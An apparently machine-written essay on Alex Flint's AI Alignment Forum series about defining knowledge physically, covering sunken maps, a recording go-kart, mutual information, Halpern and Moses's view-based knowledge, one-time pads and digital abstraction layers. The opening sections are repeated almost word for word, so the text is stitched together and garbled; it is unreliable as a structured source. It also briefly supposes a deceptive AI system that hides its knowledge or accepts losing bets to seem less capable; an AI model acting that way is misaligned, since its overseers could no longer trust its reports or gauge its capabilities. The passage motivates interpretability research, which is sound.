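# Knowledge Contained in a Physical Region: Intrinsic Content and Content an Agent Can Extract

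## A sunken map, a data recorder and two senses of knowledge

When people say that a book, map or hard drive contains knowledge, they can mean two things. The first concerns the object alone. Its ink or magnetic pattern matches some part of the world, so the state of that part follows, at least roughly, from the state of the object. The second is that somebody could read the object, learn from it and act on what they learned. The difference doesn't matter for most books and maps, because a reader is close at hand. It matters when a record is out of reach, or when the machine carrying a record cannot read it.

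In one example, someone on a sailing ship draws an accurate map of the coast as the ship sails along it. The ship then sinks, and nobody ashore ever sees the map or steers by it. In another example, a computer drives a go-kart around a track by going straight until the kart bumps into a wall, making a small correction and continuing. A hard drive on the kart records all the readings from its sensors, but the driving program never consults the drive. Does the map contain knowledge of the coast, and does the drive contain knowledge of the track?

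The independent researcher Alex Flint devised both examples. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of six posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) asked what it would mean, in terms of physics, for knowledge to accumulate within one region of a closed system. A region is any bounded part of a physical system, such as a sheet of paper, a hard drive or an area of a brain, described only by its physical state.

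### Flint's question and its constraints

In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone claims that knowledge is accumulating at one spot in the container, and Flint asks what would make the claim true. Flint then replaces the container with a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The person testing the claim does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where any agent ends and its environment begins, or which process is doing the computing. In the barest version there is only a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next, and the claim is about some of those numbers.

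Flint wants necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge that anything able to exert goal-directed influence over the future would have to meet. The conditions may not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, although a definition of knowledge could include its own definition of an agent, built up from physical parts. Flint is not trying to provide a practical method for detecting or limiting knowledge.

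Leaving agents out is unusual, since philosophers mostly start from a subject who believes something and has good reasons for it. That works well enough for people, because we already know where the person is. In the sealed container, whether anything counts as an agent is part of what the tester wants to find out, so a definition that starts with an agent assumes too much. Flint also distrusts the standard agent model, which separates the agent from its environment and gives it a decision procedure that never changes. The hope is that the accumulation of knowledge could instead be used to identify which systems are agents. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer closing in on the square root of two and a team building a house all reach a narrow range of end states despite disturbances, but only the team accumulates knowledge along the way. Natural selection is also a useful case, because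 genomes accumulate what Flint calls genetic knowledge without anybody learning anything.

The other restriction, which comes from AI safety, is that the answer should not depend on what a machine reports about itself. Developers produce machine learning systems through large automated searches and often understand the results poorly, so they may deploy a system that has learned more than they expected. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has accumulated knowledge about how the people in its home behave. Asking the machine doesn't help if it might be deceiving its owners. A reader, duck_master, suggested looking at which bets a system would accept, but Flint replied that a deceptive system might take a loss now to seem less capable. Flint therefore wants a definition that someone could apply by examining the machine's internals.

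While answering readers, Flint drew two further conclusions from the vacuum cleaner example. If the machine is building a model of human psychology, Flint is concerned even if it never acts on the model, which counts against any definition of knowledge that requires action. Flint is less concerned if the machine has only recorded videos of people, even if somebody could construct such a model from them. Flint wants "something like action-readiness" in addition to information. The first conclusion suggests that the map counts as knowledge, but the second suggests discounting the data recorder.

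### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on the match between a region and the world, and it needs only a few concepts.

A state is a description of how something is at a given moment, in as much detail as the question requires. Suppose the coast has one safe harbor, in one of four bays, and nothing else about the coast matters. The coast then has four possible states. Before the survey, the crew considers each bay equally likely to have the harbor, so it gives each a probability of 1/4. An assignment of probabilities to all the possible states is a probability distribution.

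A bit is the amount of uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The crew could locate the harbor with two such questions: whether it lies in the northern pair of bays, and then which bay of the pair it is. The crew's uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. Entropy is the general measure of this uncertainty. For a quantity X whose possible states x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

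H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With four states at 1/4 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If the crew instead gave one bay a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the entropy would be about 1.36 bits, because there would be less left to find out.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing's state reduces uncertainty about another's. Write X for the position of the harbor and M for the mark on the map. Then

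I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X | M) is the entropy that remains, on average, for somebody who has learned the mark. If the mark always matches the harbor, nothing remains, and the map has 2 bits of mutual information with the coast. A rougher sheet that shows only "north" or "south" has 1 bit. A blank sheet has none. In between are maps by fallible cartographers. If the cartographer marks the right bay nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, about 0.63 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 1.37 bits.

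Mutual information depends on the probability of each possible combination of marks and coast, so it can't be calculated from one map and one coast alone. Someone has to specify which other coasts and marks were possible and how probable each combination was. The formula doesn't include a reader, so an accurate map has its 2 bits whether it is in the chart room, in a locked safe or on the seabed, as long as the ink stays in place.

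The same arithmetic works for the kart. Suppose the track has ten corners, each equally likely to turn left or right, independently of the others. The layout then has 10 bits of entropy. After a full lap, a drive with good sensor recordings has all 10 bits of mutual information with the layout, since the readings determine the order of the turns. A more sophisticated kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans for it. If its program models only the next corner, that model has 1 bit of mutual information with the layout. The drive therefore has more mutual information with the layout than the model does, even though no program reads the drive and the model steers a kart.

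The numbers are invented, but Flint accepts the ordering. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) agrees that the recording kart has higher mutual information with its environment than the planning kart, and treats this as a reason to think that mutual information is the wrong definition of knowledge.

### What Flint concludes about each example

In that post, Flint tries a replacement that ties knowledge to action. A system has knowledge to the extent that its performance has become sensitive to its particular environment. Flint would test this by moving a kart without warning to a different track and looking for a drop in performance. The planning kart's performance drops, but the recording kart's does not, because that kart was only ever reacting to walls. Flint concludes that the recording kart "does not have as much knowledge of its environment" as the planning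 kart, and is pleased that this matches intuition.

The ship is a problem for the same proposal. Nobody uses the map, so a test of performance would detect no knowledge. Flint rejects that result in this case. Anybody who boarded the ship would see an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be "strange to deny that this map constitutes knowledge" merely because nobody used it afterwards.

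In the discussion of the opening post, Flint considers a ship sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, though nobody on board knows this. Flint would still say that knowledge is accumulating on the ship as the map takes shape. So the map's status as knowledge cannot depend on whether the ship could have survived and somebody could have used the map, at least if "could have" means that there was a real chance in the circumstances.

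Flint claims that the recording kart has less knowledge than the planning kart, not that it has none. Elsewhere in the series, Flint says it is reasonable to credit a data recorder with "nonzero knowledge". The objection there is to a measure on which a system always loses knowledge when it replaces its raw sensor data with a model derived from that data. Somebody can consistently hold that the map has knowledge, that the recorder has some, and that the planning kart has more.

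I don't think this removes the difficulty, however.

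## A sunken map, a data recorder and two senses of knowledge

When people say that a book, map or hard drive contains knowledge, they can mean two things. They can mean that the object itself, through its ink or magnetic pattern, matches some part of the world, so that the state of that part follows, at least roughly, from the state of the object. They can also mean that somebody could read the object, learn from it and act accordingly. The difference does not matter for most books and maps, because a reader is close at hand. It matters when a record is out of reach, or when the machine that carries the record cannot read it.

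In one example, somebody on a sailing ship draws an accurate map of a coast as the ship passes it. The ship then sinks, and nobody ashore ever sees the map or steers by it. In another, a computer drives a go-kart around a track by going straight until the kart hits a wall, making a small correction, and continuing. A hard drive on the kart records all the readings from its sensors, but the driving program never reads the drive. Does the sunken map contain knowledge of the coast, and does the drive contain knowledge of the track?

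Both examples come from *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of six posts on the AI Alignment Forum by the independent researcher Alex Flint. Flint asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate within one region of a closed physical system. A region here is any bounded part of a physical system, such as a sheet of paper, a hard drive or an area of a brain, and only its physical state matters.

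### Flint's question and its constraints

In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a closed shipping container holding animals, plants and computers. Somebody points to one spot inside and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. The question is what would make that claim true. Flint then replaces the container with a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The person testing the claim does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where any agent ends and its environment begins, or which process is doing the computing. In the simplest version, there is only a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next, and the claim is that knowledge is accumulating in some of them.

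Flint wants necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge that anything able to exert goal-directed influence over the future would have to meet. The conditions may not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, although a definition of knowledge could include its own definition of an agent, built up from physical parts. Flint does not aim to provide a practical method for detecting or limiting knowledge.

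Leaving agents out is unusual, since philosophers mostly start from a subject who believes something and has good reasons for it. That works well enough for people, because we already know where the person is. In the closed container, whether anything counts as an agent is part of what the tester wants to find out, so a definition that begins with an agent assumes too much. Flint also distrusts the standard agent model, which separates the agent from its environment and gives it a fixed decision procedure. Flint hopes that the accumulation of knowledge could instead be used to identify which systems are agents. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer closing in on the square root of two and a team building a house all reach a narrow range of end states despite disturbances, but only the team accumulates knowledge along the way.

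The other restriction, which comes from AI safety, is that the answer should not depend on what a machine reports about itself. Developers produce machine learning systems by large automated searches and often understand the results poorly, so they may deploy a system that has acquired more knowledge than they expected. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has accumulated knowledge about the behavior of the people who share its home. Asking the machine doesn't help if it might be deceiving its owners. A reader called duck_master suggested looking at which bets a system would accept, and Flint replied that a deceptive system might accept a loss now to seem less capable. Flint would therefore like a definition that people could apply by examining the machine's internals.

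While answering readers, Flint drew two further conclusions from the vacuum cleaner example. If the machine is building a model of human psychology, Flint is concerned whether or not it ever acts on the model, which counts against any definition of knowledge that requires action. Flint is less concerned if the machine has only recorded videos of people, even if somebody could construct such a model from the videos. Flint wants "something like action-readiness" on top of information. Given the first conclusion, it is natural to count the map as knowledge, and given the second, it is natural to discount the data recorder.

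### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on the match between a region and the world, and it needs only a few concepts.

A state is a description of how something is at a given moment, in as much detail as the question requires. Suppose the coast has one safe harbor, which lies in one of four bays, and nothing else about the coast matters. The coast then has four possible states. Before the survey, the crew considers each bay equally likely to hold the harbor, so it gives each state a probability of 1/4. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible state in this way.

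A bit is the amount of uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The crew could locate the harbor with two such questions: whether it lies in the northern pair of bays, and then which bay of the pair it is. The crew's uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. Entropy is the general measure of this uncertainty. For a quantity X whose possible states x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

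H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With four states at 1/4 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If the crew had a strong hunch and gave one bay a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy would be about 1.36 bits, because they would have less left to find out.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing's state reduces uncertainty about another's. Write X for the position of the harbor and M for the mark on the map. Then

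I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X | M) is the entropy that remains, on average, for somebody who has learned the mark. If the mark always matches the harbor, nothing remains, and the map has 2 bits of mutual information with the coast. A rougher sheet that shows only "north" or "south" has 1 bit. A blank sheet has none. In between are maps by fallible cartographers. If the cartographer marks the right bay nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, about 0.63 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 1.37 bits.

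Mutual information depends on how probable each possible combination of marks and coast was. Someone has to specify the possible combinations and their probabilities, because a single map and a single coast don't determine them. The formula has no term for a reader, so an accurate map has its 2 bits whether it is in the chart room, in a locked safe or on the seabed, as long as the ink stays in place.

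The same calculation works for the kart. Suppose the track has ten corners, each equally likely to turn left or right, independently of the others. The layout then has 10 bits of entropy. After a full lap, a drive with good sensor recordings has 10 bits of mutual information with the layout, since the order of the corners can be worked out from the readings. A more sophisticated kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans for it. If its program models only the next corner, that model has 1 bit of mutual information with the layout. The drive therefore has more information about the track than the model used to steer the kart, even though no program reads the drive.

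These numbers are only an illustration, but Flint (2021) accepts in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* that the recording kart has higher mutual information with its environment than the planning kart does. Flint treats this as a reason to look for a different definition of knowledge.

### What Flint concludes about each example

In that post, Flint tries a replacement that ties knowledge to action. On this proposal, a system has knowledge to the extent that its performance has become sensitive to its particular environment. Flint would test this by moving a kart to a different track without warning and checking whether its performance drops. Only the planning kart's performance drops. Flint concludes that the recording kart "does not have as much knowledge of its environment" as the planning kart, and welcomes the result because it matches intuition.

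The ship is a problem for the same proposal. Nobody uses the map, so a test of performance detects no knowledge. Flint rejects this result. Anybody who boarded the ship would see an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be "strange to deny that this map constitutes knowledge" merely because nobody used it afterwards.

The map's status as knowledge cannot depend on whether the ship could have survived and somebody could have used the map. In the discussion of the opening post, Flint considers a ship sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, though nobody on board knows this. Flint would still say that knowledge is accumulating on the ship as the map takes shape.

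Flint claims that the recording kart has less knowledge than the planning kart, not that it has none. Elsewhere in the series, Flint says it is reasonable to credit a data recorder with "nonzero knowledge". Flint's objection there is to a measure on which a system always loses knowledge when it replaces its raw sensor data with a model derived from that data. It is consistent to hold that the map and the recorder both have knowledge and that the planning kart has more than the recorder.

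This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The performance test gives the recording kart no credit for its data drive, because the kart would score the same if a mechanic took the drive out. The sunken map gets the same null result. Flint takes this result as a success for the test in the case of the kart, but as a refutation of the test in the case of the ship.

### The comment that separates two senses

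A reader noticed the mismatch and replied under the post that Flint's examples implicitly rely on different senses of "containing knowledge", which we can call intrinsic content and extractable content. Intrinsic content is what a region's state implies about the rest of the world, whether or not any agent can get at it. Extractable content is what a given agent can get out of a region, weighted by how easily it can do so. An agent here is anything that can act differently depending on what it reads, such as a navigator or a kart's control system. According to the reader, the sunken map contains knowledge in the intrinsic sense, and the kart with the recorder does not contain much in the extractable sense. Each of Flint's judgments is then reasonable for the sense it relies on.

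The reader supported this by applying Flint's reason for counting the map as knowledge to the data recorder. Instead of boarding the ship and seeing an accurate map in the making, we retrieve the data recorder and see accurate sensor recordings in the making. The rest of the reasoning is unchanged, so it would be strange to deny that the data recorder constitutes knowledge simply because nobody later used it. If the lack of any use did disqualify the recorder, it would disqualify the map as well. The reader concluded that, without the distinction, we should say that both examples contain knowledge or that neither does.

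The argument seems correct, but it shows only that Flint's stated reason fails to separate the two cases, and another reason might succeed. The reader mentioned one candidate, that a driver would need less computation to choose turns from a map than from raw sensor data, but treated this as separate from whether anybody uses the record.

In a comment on Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson developed a similar idea that might preserve both judgments. Thompson distinguished physical obstacles, such as a safe around the map or a long distance to it, from the complexity of working out an answer from a mass of sensor readings. Thompson preferred a definition of knowledge that takes account of complexity but not physical obstacles, because a map seems to contain knowledge even at the bottom of the ocean. On that view, a single sense of "knowledge" covers both the map and the recorder, and the map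 ranks higher.

This position is coherent, but it cannot support Flint's conclusion about the kart. Suppose we replace the sensor readings on the drive with a finished plan of the track, as easy to use as any map. The driving program still never reads the drive, the kart still bumps its way around, and the drive still gets no credit on the performance test. The kart scores low because the driving program isn't connected to the drive, just as sailors aren't connected to a sunken map.

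The map feels much more like knowledge than the data recorder does, perhaps because we expect it to have readers. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post about action, suggested that our own model of the world leads us to expect that agents in the environment can read maps, so we classify a map as knowledge before we have seen anybody use it. Steiner added that predicting this from atomic positions alone would produce odd results in edge cases, unless the prediction included a model of who might be around to read. If this is right, our intuition about the map depends partly on extractable content, because we imagine a sailor who could read it. Fewer people picture somebody reading a kart's sensor log. That would explain why the two examples strike us differently, but it gives no reason to judge them differently.

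### How the answers depend on the agent

Both regions contain knowledge in the intrinsic sense. If the numbers above hold, the sheet of paper has 2 bits about the harbor and the drive has 10 bits about the corners. Neither amount depends on whether the paper is under water or whether the kart's program uses the drive.

Extractable content is defined only relative to a particular agent. For the kart's controller it is zero, because no signal passes from the drive to the controller. For sailors who arrive after the sinking it is also zero or close to it, since they cannot reach the map and may not know it exists. So neither region counts as containing knowledge for these agents.

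Suppose the agents change but the regions stay the same. An engineer takes the drive out of the kart, connects it to a computer and works out the order of the corners. For the engineer, the drive has up to 10 bits of extractable content, minus some amount for the effort. Similarly, a crew member standing over the map the day before the sinking can see at a glance which bay has the harbor, so the extractable content is the full 2 bits, with almost no effort. The readings on the drive are the same for the engineer as they were for the controller, and the marks on the paper are the same before the sinking as just after it. In both cases, the intrinsic content stays fixed while the extractable content goes from none of it to nearly all of it.

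Whether the map or the recorder has more extractable content therefore depends on which agents are compared. The recorder has more when the agents are an engineer with the drive on the bench and a sailor who arrives too late, but the map has more when they are the kart's controller and the crew member with the map. Flint's original pair of judgments resembles the second comparison, except that the ship has already sunk with the crew member aboard.

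Extractable content also differs from what Flint's performance test measures, because it includes whatever an agent could get from the map, even if the agent never uses it. A crew member who can read the map but stays in a hammock all day has access to everything on it, but the test detects nothing because none of their actions depend on the map.

The distinction helps interpret Flint's remark, in the discussion of the storm, that the knowledge a ship accumulates "is lost when the sailing ship sinks". If the storm tears the map to pieces, the knowledge is lost in both senses. But if the map sinks in a watertight chest, its intrinsic content survives, because the marks on the paper have not changed, while the extractable content is gone for the crew and for anybody ashore. In ordinary speech we would still call the knowledge lost, which suggests that we use the intrinsic sense when we say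 that the ship *had* knowledge and the extractable sense when we say that it *lost* it.

The same distinction makes Flint's two reactions to the robot vacuum cleaner consistent. Videos of the household may have a great deal of intrinsic content about human behavior, but if the machine's controller cannot analyze them, their extractable content for that controller is low. A finished model of human psychology that the controller can consult has high extractable content even before the machine acts on it, and that is enough to worry Flint. The videos still have considerable extractable content for a company that can download them and analyze them on its own computers, and the vacuum cleaner's owner might reasonably mind that too.

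So the safety motive seems to favor extractable content, while the judgment about the map favors intrinsic content. Extractable content is harder to reconcile with Flint's constraints because it refers to an agent. The constraints permit this if the definition also specifies in physical terms what an agent is, and "anything that can act differently depending on what it reads" is at least a start. Anyone testing a claim about the closed shipping container would have to find a part that fits this description before giving any figure for extractable content. A figure for intrinsic content requires only the region, the rest of the container and a probability distribution over their joint states.

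## What a region's state implies about the rest of the world

Any measure of a region's intrinsic content depends on what else could have been true, such as which coasts the crew could have met or which tracks the kart could have driven. Mutual information is calculated from the probabilities of these possibilities and expressed in bits. In the 1980s, computer scientists working on networks and robots developed a logical alternative that doesn't use probabilities. Under their definition, a region's state contains a fact if that fact holds in every possibility consistent with the state. Both approaches suit intrinsic content because neither involves a reader, but both have the problem that rocks and computer cases also count as containing a great deal of it.

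### A log with mistakes

A perfect log of the kart's ten left-or-right corners carries all 10 bits of the layout, and so does a perfect map, even though the log is a list of letters and the map is a drawing. Now suppose the sensors are unreliable, so each log entry independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. If an entry reads "left", there is a 90% chance that the corner turns left. The remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the entry removes about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Over ten corners, the log carries about 5.3 bits.

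A log with nine entries in ten correct carries only about half of the information because nothing in it shows which entries are wrong. If the recorder left a gap whenever it failed, and failed 10% of the time, the log would carry 9 bits. If exactly one entry in every log were wrong, and it was equally likely to be any of the ten, the remaining uncertainty would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the log would carry about 6.7. A log that is always wrong about every corner carries all 10 bits, because reversing each entry gives the layout. Mutual information therefore measures how far the log narrows down the layout, given the recorder's pattern of errors, rather than how many entries are correct.

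To measure the quantity in a closed container, Flint would set up the same system many times. Suppose the container holds a computer that scans the interior with a camera, finds a certain object and stores its location. The tester puts the object somewhere different in each trial and notes the physical state of the computer after the scan. With enough trials, the tester can estimate how probable each combination of states is and calculate

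I(R; W) = H(R) + H(W) − H(R, W)

where R is the state of the region, W is the state of the world outside it, and H(R, W) is the entropy of the two together. This is equivalent to the earlier formula. The result goes up as the computer finds the object, whatever code it uses to store the location, and the tester doesn't need to know that the region is a computer.

The formula gives the same value if R and W are swapped, so by this measure the track contains as much information about the log as the log contains about the track. Yet nobody would say that the track knows about the log. For knowledge to run in only one direction, the definition needs something more than mutual information, such as the fact that the track caused the log.

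### Facts that hold in every possibility

Engineers who design computer networks often talk about what a processor knows. For example, they might say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) set out to make this way of talking precise in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

Their definition starts with the set R of all possible runs of the system, where a run is one complete history of the system from time 0 onwards. A point is a run together with a time. At each point, every processor has a view, which may be everything it has observed so far or some part of that, such as its current memory. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor if it has the same view at both. A processor then knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point that it cannot distinguish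 from that one. In symbols, processor p knows φ at the point (r, t) if and only if

φ holds at every point (r′, t′) in R with v(p, r′, t′) = v(p, r, t)

where v gives the processor's view. Suppose the view includes a kart log that is always right. The log then has "left" for the third corner only at points where the third corner turns left, so the processor knows that it turns left.

Under this definition, a processor can know only true things, because the actual point is always among the points it cannot distinguish from the actual one. It knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it doesn't, it knows that too. These properties follow from the way the definition groups points with the same view, and they involve no reflection by the processor.

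Halpern and Moses acknowledge that a processor may have such knowledge without being "aware" of it and without performing any particular computation to obtain it. In the most extreme case, a processor, which could be an inert object such as a brick, has the same view at every point and so cannot distinguish any point from another. It still knows every fact that holds at all points of the system.

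They do not regard this as the only correct definition. For some purposes, they suggest, a processor should count as knowing a fact only if its database explicitly contains it. When knowledge must correspond closely to what processors can do, it often has to depend on their computing power too. The generous definition is useful in proofs of impossibility. If a processor could not perform a task even with everything that follows from its complete history, no improvement to its program would help. Similarly, a region's intrinsic content sets an upper limit on what any agent could learn about the world from the region alone.

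In the kart example, the controller doesn't know the layout if the view contains only the controller's memory, but the kart does know it if the view contains every state on the kart, including the drive. Halpern and Moses also define a group's distributed knowledge as whatever would follow from its members' combined views. If we treat the controller and the drive as members of a group, the two have distributed knowledge of the layout even though no signal ever passes between them.

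When a record is free of error, the logical definition and mutual information agree. A log that correctly gives seven corners and omits three leaves 8 of the 1,024 possible layouts. A processor with that log in view knows seven turns, and the log carries 7 bits. With errors, the two measures no longer agree. If a log has entries for all ten corners and each entry has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, any log could occur with any layout, so for each corner there is a point with the same log and the opposite turn. The processor knows nothing about any corner, yet the log carries 5.3 bits. When a fact never varies, a processor can know it even though the log carries no information about it. If every possible track starts with a left turn, a processor with a blank log knows that this one does, but the log carries no bits about that turn.

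### Information without stored sentences

Halpern and Moses credit the idea of view-based knowledge to Cynthia Dwork and Stanley Rosenschein, who independently suggested particular versions. Rosenschein was interested in robots. AI researchers commonly held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this view with his situated-automata approach, which analyzes knowledge as a relation over time between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. The analyst uses logic to describe the machine, which need not store any logical formulas itself. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, showed that a definition of knowledge in terms of correlation satisfies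 the same logical laws as Halpern and Moses's definition.

The version in Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, comes close to Flint's idea of a region. It starts with locations, which can be physical parts or the registers of a computer, and each location has some value at each time. A world w is a complete history of these values, and only worlds that obey the relevant laws count as possible. If location a has the value v, its information is the set of all the world-time pairs at which it has that value:

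M(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v}

The location carries the information that φ if φ holds at every pair in this set. This is the view-based definition with the processor replaced by a location, which doesn't have to be able to run a program.

In one of Rosenschein's examples, a location in a machine has two fields. The first shows whether the entry is valid, and the second gives a lower bound on the age of a person named Fred. The value [1, 14] carries the information that Fred is at least 14. If 18-year-olds can vote, [1, 18] also carries the information that Fred can vote, though nothing in the machine refers to voting. A finite value can carry the information expressed by infinitely many sentences because the machine doesn't need to store any of them.

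*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 overview of the approach, quotes Kaelbling's example of how engineers could use it. A programmer specifies that whenever a certain input bit is on, it is raining, and that whenever it is raining, the ground is wet. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A compiler does the reasoning in advance and produces a circuit, which in the simplest case could be a wire from the input to the output. When on, the output bit carries the information that the ground is wet, even though the finished machine contains no sentence about rain or wet ground and makes no inferences.

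In the logical version, if one location carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the pair carries the information that both p and q. Adding locations therefore never undoes a conclusion, which is convenient for anyone building large machines. Probabilities don't combine this way. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that when Rosenschein and Michal Irani extended the theory to probabilistic correlations, they found that a condition could be highly probable given one component's state but highly improbable given the states of others. To handle this, they had the designer specify probability bounds that would still hold as more of the machine's state was considered.

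### The computer's case, the rock and the perfect map of itself

All these definitions give sensible results for logs, maps and circuits. Flint objects to mutual information because of everything else in the container. Photons from the object reach the computer's camera, but they also reach every other surface in its line of sight. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond where it lands, so over time the object leaves a microscopic imprint on its surroundings. The imprint on the computer's metal case could have high mutual information with the object's position. By this definition, the case would then contain knowledge of where the object is, perhaps as much as the computer's memory does.

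A rock orbiting the Earth raises the same problem on a larger scale, because light from the Earth continually alters its surface, and some of that light has bounced off people and their belongings. In a summary of Flint's series, Rohin Shah made the general point that almost any part of the real world shares a great deal of information with everything around it. A definition meant to locate where in the container knowledge is accumulating would therefore pick out almost every spot. According to Flint, the problem is that mutual information doesn't measure whether information is useful and accessible.

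Flint also considers self-knowledge. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and builds up a circuit diagram seems to be learning about itself. But the mutual information between anything and itself is simply its entropy:

I(R; R) = H(R) − H(R | R) = H(R)

If nothing enters the computer from outside, drawing the diagram doesn't raise this figure, because the circuit already determines what the diagram will look like. The mutual information between a region and the whole system, including the region itself, is also H(R), so by this measure even a rock contains complete information about itself.

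This objection seems weaker than the one about imprints. A reader's question about whether some part of the computer accumulates knowledge about the whole suggests an easy repair. If the tester treats the memory that stores the diagram as the region and the processor as the world, their mutual information starts at zero and grows as the diagram takes shape. This works only if the circuit differs between trials. If every trial uses the same model of processor, the circuit has no entropy, and even a perfect diagram carries 0 bits of information about it.

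### How intrinsic the quantity is

So the same diagram can carry many bits or none, depending on which processors the tester includes in the trials. A one-time pad can show this dependence more clearly. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, raised that example in a comment on Flint's argument about the computer's case.

Suppose somebody has a correct list A of the track's ten turns and wants to keep it secret. They flip a fair coin for each corner and write the ten results on a separate sheet B, which is the key. They then make a third sheet C, on which they reverse every entry for which the coin came up heads and leave the others alone. If C has "left" for the third corner, either the corner turns left and the coin came up tails, or the corner turns right and the coin came up heads. These are equally likely, so C gives no reason to expect one turn more than the other. The same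 applies to every corner, and

I(A; C) = 0 bits, but I(A; C | B) = 10 bits

where the second figure is what C reveals to somebody who already has the key. The key alone also carries 0 bits, since it records only coin flips. Two sheets with nothing on them about the track, taken separately, together determine the whole layout. No amount of computation would get the message out of C alone, which distinguishes the one-time pad from most everyday encryption.

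One way to supply the key is to enlarge the region to include both sheets, since a larger region can carry more information. The other is to keep the region the same and change the set of possibilities. Suppose the person flips new coins for each trial in one series, but reuses a single key throughout another. A copy of sheet C from the first series could have the same marks as a copy from the second, yet C carries 0 bits about the track in the first series and 10 bits in the second.

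Intrinsic content therefore depends on the region, the rest of the world and a set of possibilities with their probabilities, so it is not intrinsic in the way that a sheet's mass is. The logical definitions also depend on possibilities, through the set of runs or possible worlds. A region's state implies more about the world when fewer alternatives count as possible, because there are fewer in which the state is the same and a given fact is false. This doesn't make the content depend on an agent, since how somebody generated a key is a physical fact. But it isn't a fact about the sheet, and in Flint's closed container somebody would have to decide which features to vary from one trial to the next.

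Varma used this dependence to defend mutual information. The state of the computer's case depends on the object, but also on stray light and everything else that has affected the metal. If the probability distribution reflects ignorance of these other influences, they act like the unknown key, and the imprints are too noisy to carry much information about the object. If the background were much more certain, as it is with photographic film, the imprints would carry a lot, and Varma is willing to call that an accumulation of knowledge.

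The noise described in this reply probably removes much of the information from the case, but it may not remove all of it. The one-time pad is a special example because its noise is perfectly even and so hides the message completely. Suppose instead that each of many spots on the case indicates whether the object is on the left or the right, and is wrong 49% of the time. One spot carries only about 0.0003 bits. But if the errors are independent, a majority vote among 10,000 spots is right about 98% of the time, so together the spots carry more than 0.8 bits out of 1. A metal surface has vastly more atoms than that. But the effect of an unknown lamp that changes every spot in the same way would not average out. Which of these is closer to a real computer case is a physics question, and neither Flint nor Varma gives an estimate.

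One could also try to do without a distribution. Chloe Thompson, in the discussion of Flint's opening post, proposed using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Let x be a description of the fact in question and r a description of the region's state. The region's knowledge of x would be

K(x) − K(x | r)

where K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has r as input. This applies to one map and one coast, with no need for repeated trials. It also gives credit for luck. If somebody puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to match the position of an object, the map counts as having knowledge of the position. Thompson welcomed this, because it means that we could assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing what produced the inscription.

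Thompson soon had doubts about the measure. It depends on a program's length but not its running time, so it doesn't capture how hard the information is to use. Thompson had also suggested averaging the measure over possible cases to exclude lucky matches, but found that the average is close to ordinary mutual information. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, up to a constant that could easily exceed the 10 bits in the kart example. Using the measure therefore means choosing a language instead of probabilities, although the language matters much less for long records.

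### Digital abstraction layers

Flint's own fix keeps the same probabilities but changes which features of the region count. The position of an electron in a computer's case matters only to somebody with an extraordinary microscope, while the contents of the computer's memory are robust. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but the computer treats every arrangement as either "high" or "low". If we know which cells are high and which are low, we can predict their values at the next step without knowing anything about individual electrons.

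Flint calls a grouping of a system's detailed configurations a digital abstraction layer if knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. One of Flint's examples is a construction in the Game of Life that itself runs the Game of Life, with thousands of small cells making up each large one. The current pattern of large cells is enough to predict the next. Most groupings fail this test. If we grouped the configurations by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, we couldn't predict the next group from the current one. DNA is another example of a digital abstraction layer. Many arrangements of atoms count as the same base, and each position in the sequence has one of four bases, so it stores up to 2 bits.

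Under the revised definition, knowledge is the mutual information between the groups in a region's abstraction layer and the detailed state of the whole system. Computer memory, genomes and synapses still qualify, but faint imprints on the computer's case do not, because they don't affect which group the system is in. The definition also allows for self-knowledge, which the computer with the microscope gains as its memory, described in terms of high and low cells, comes to reflect the computer's own detailed structure.

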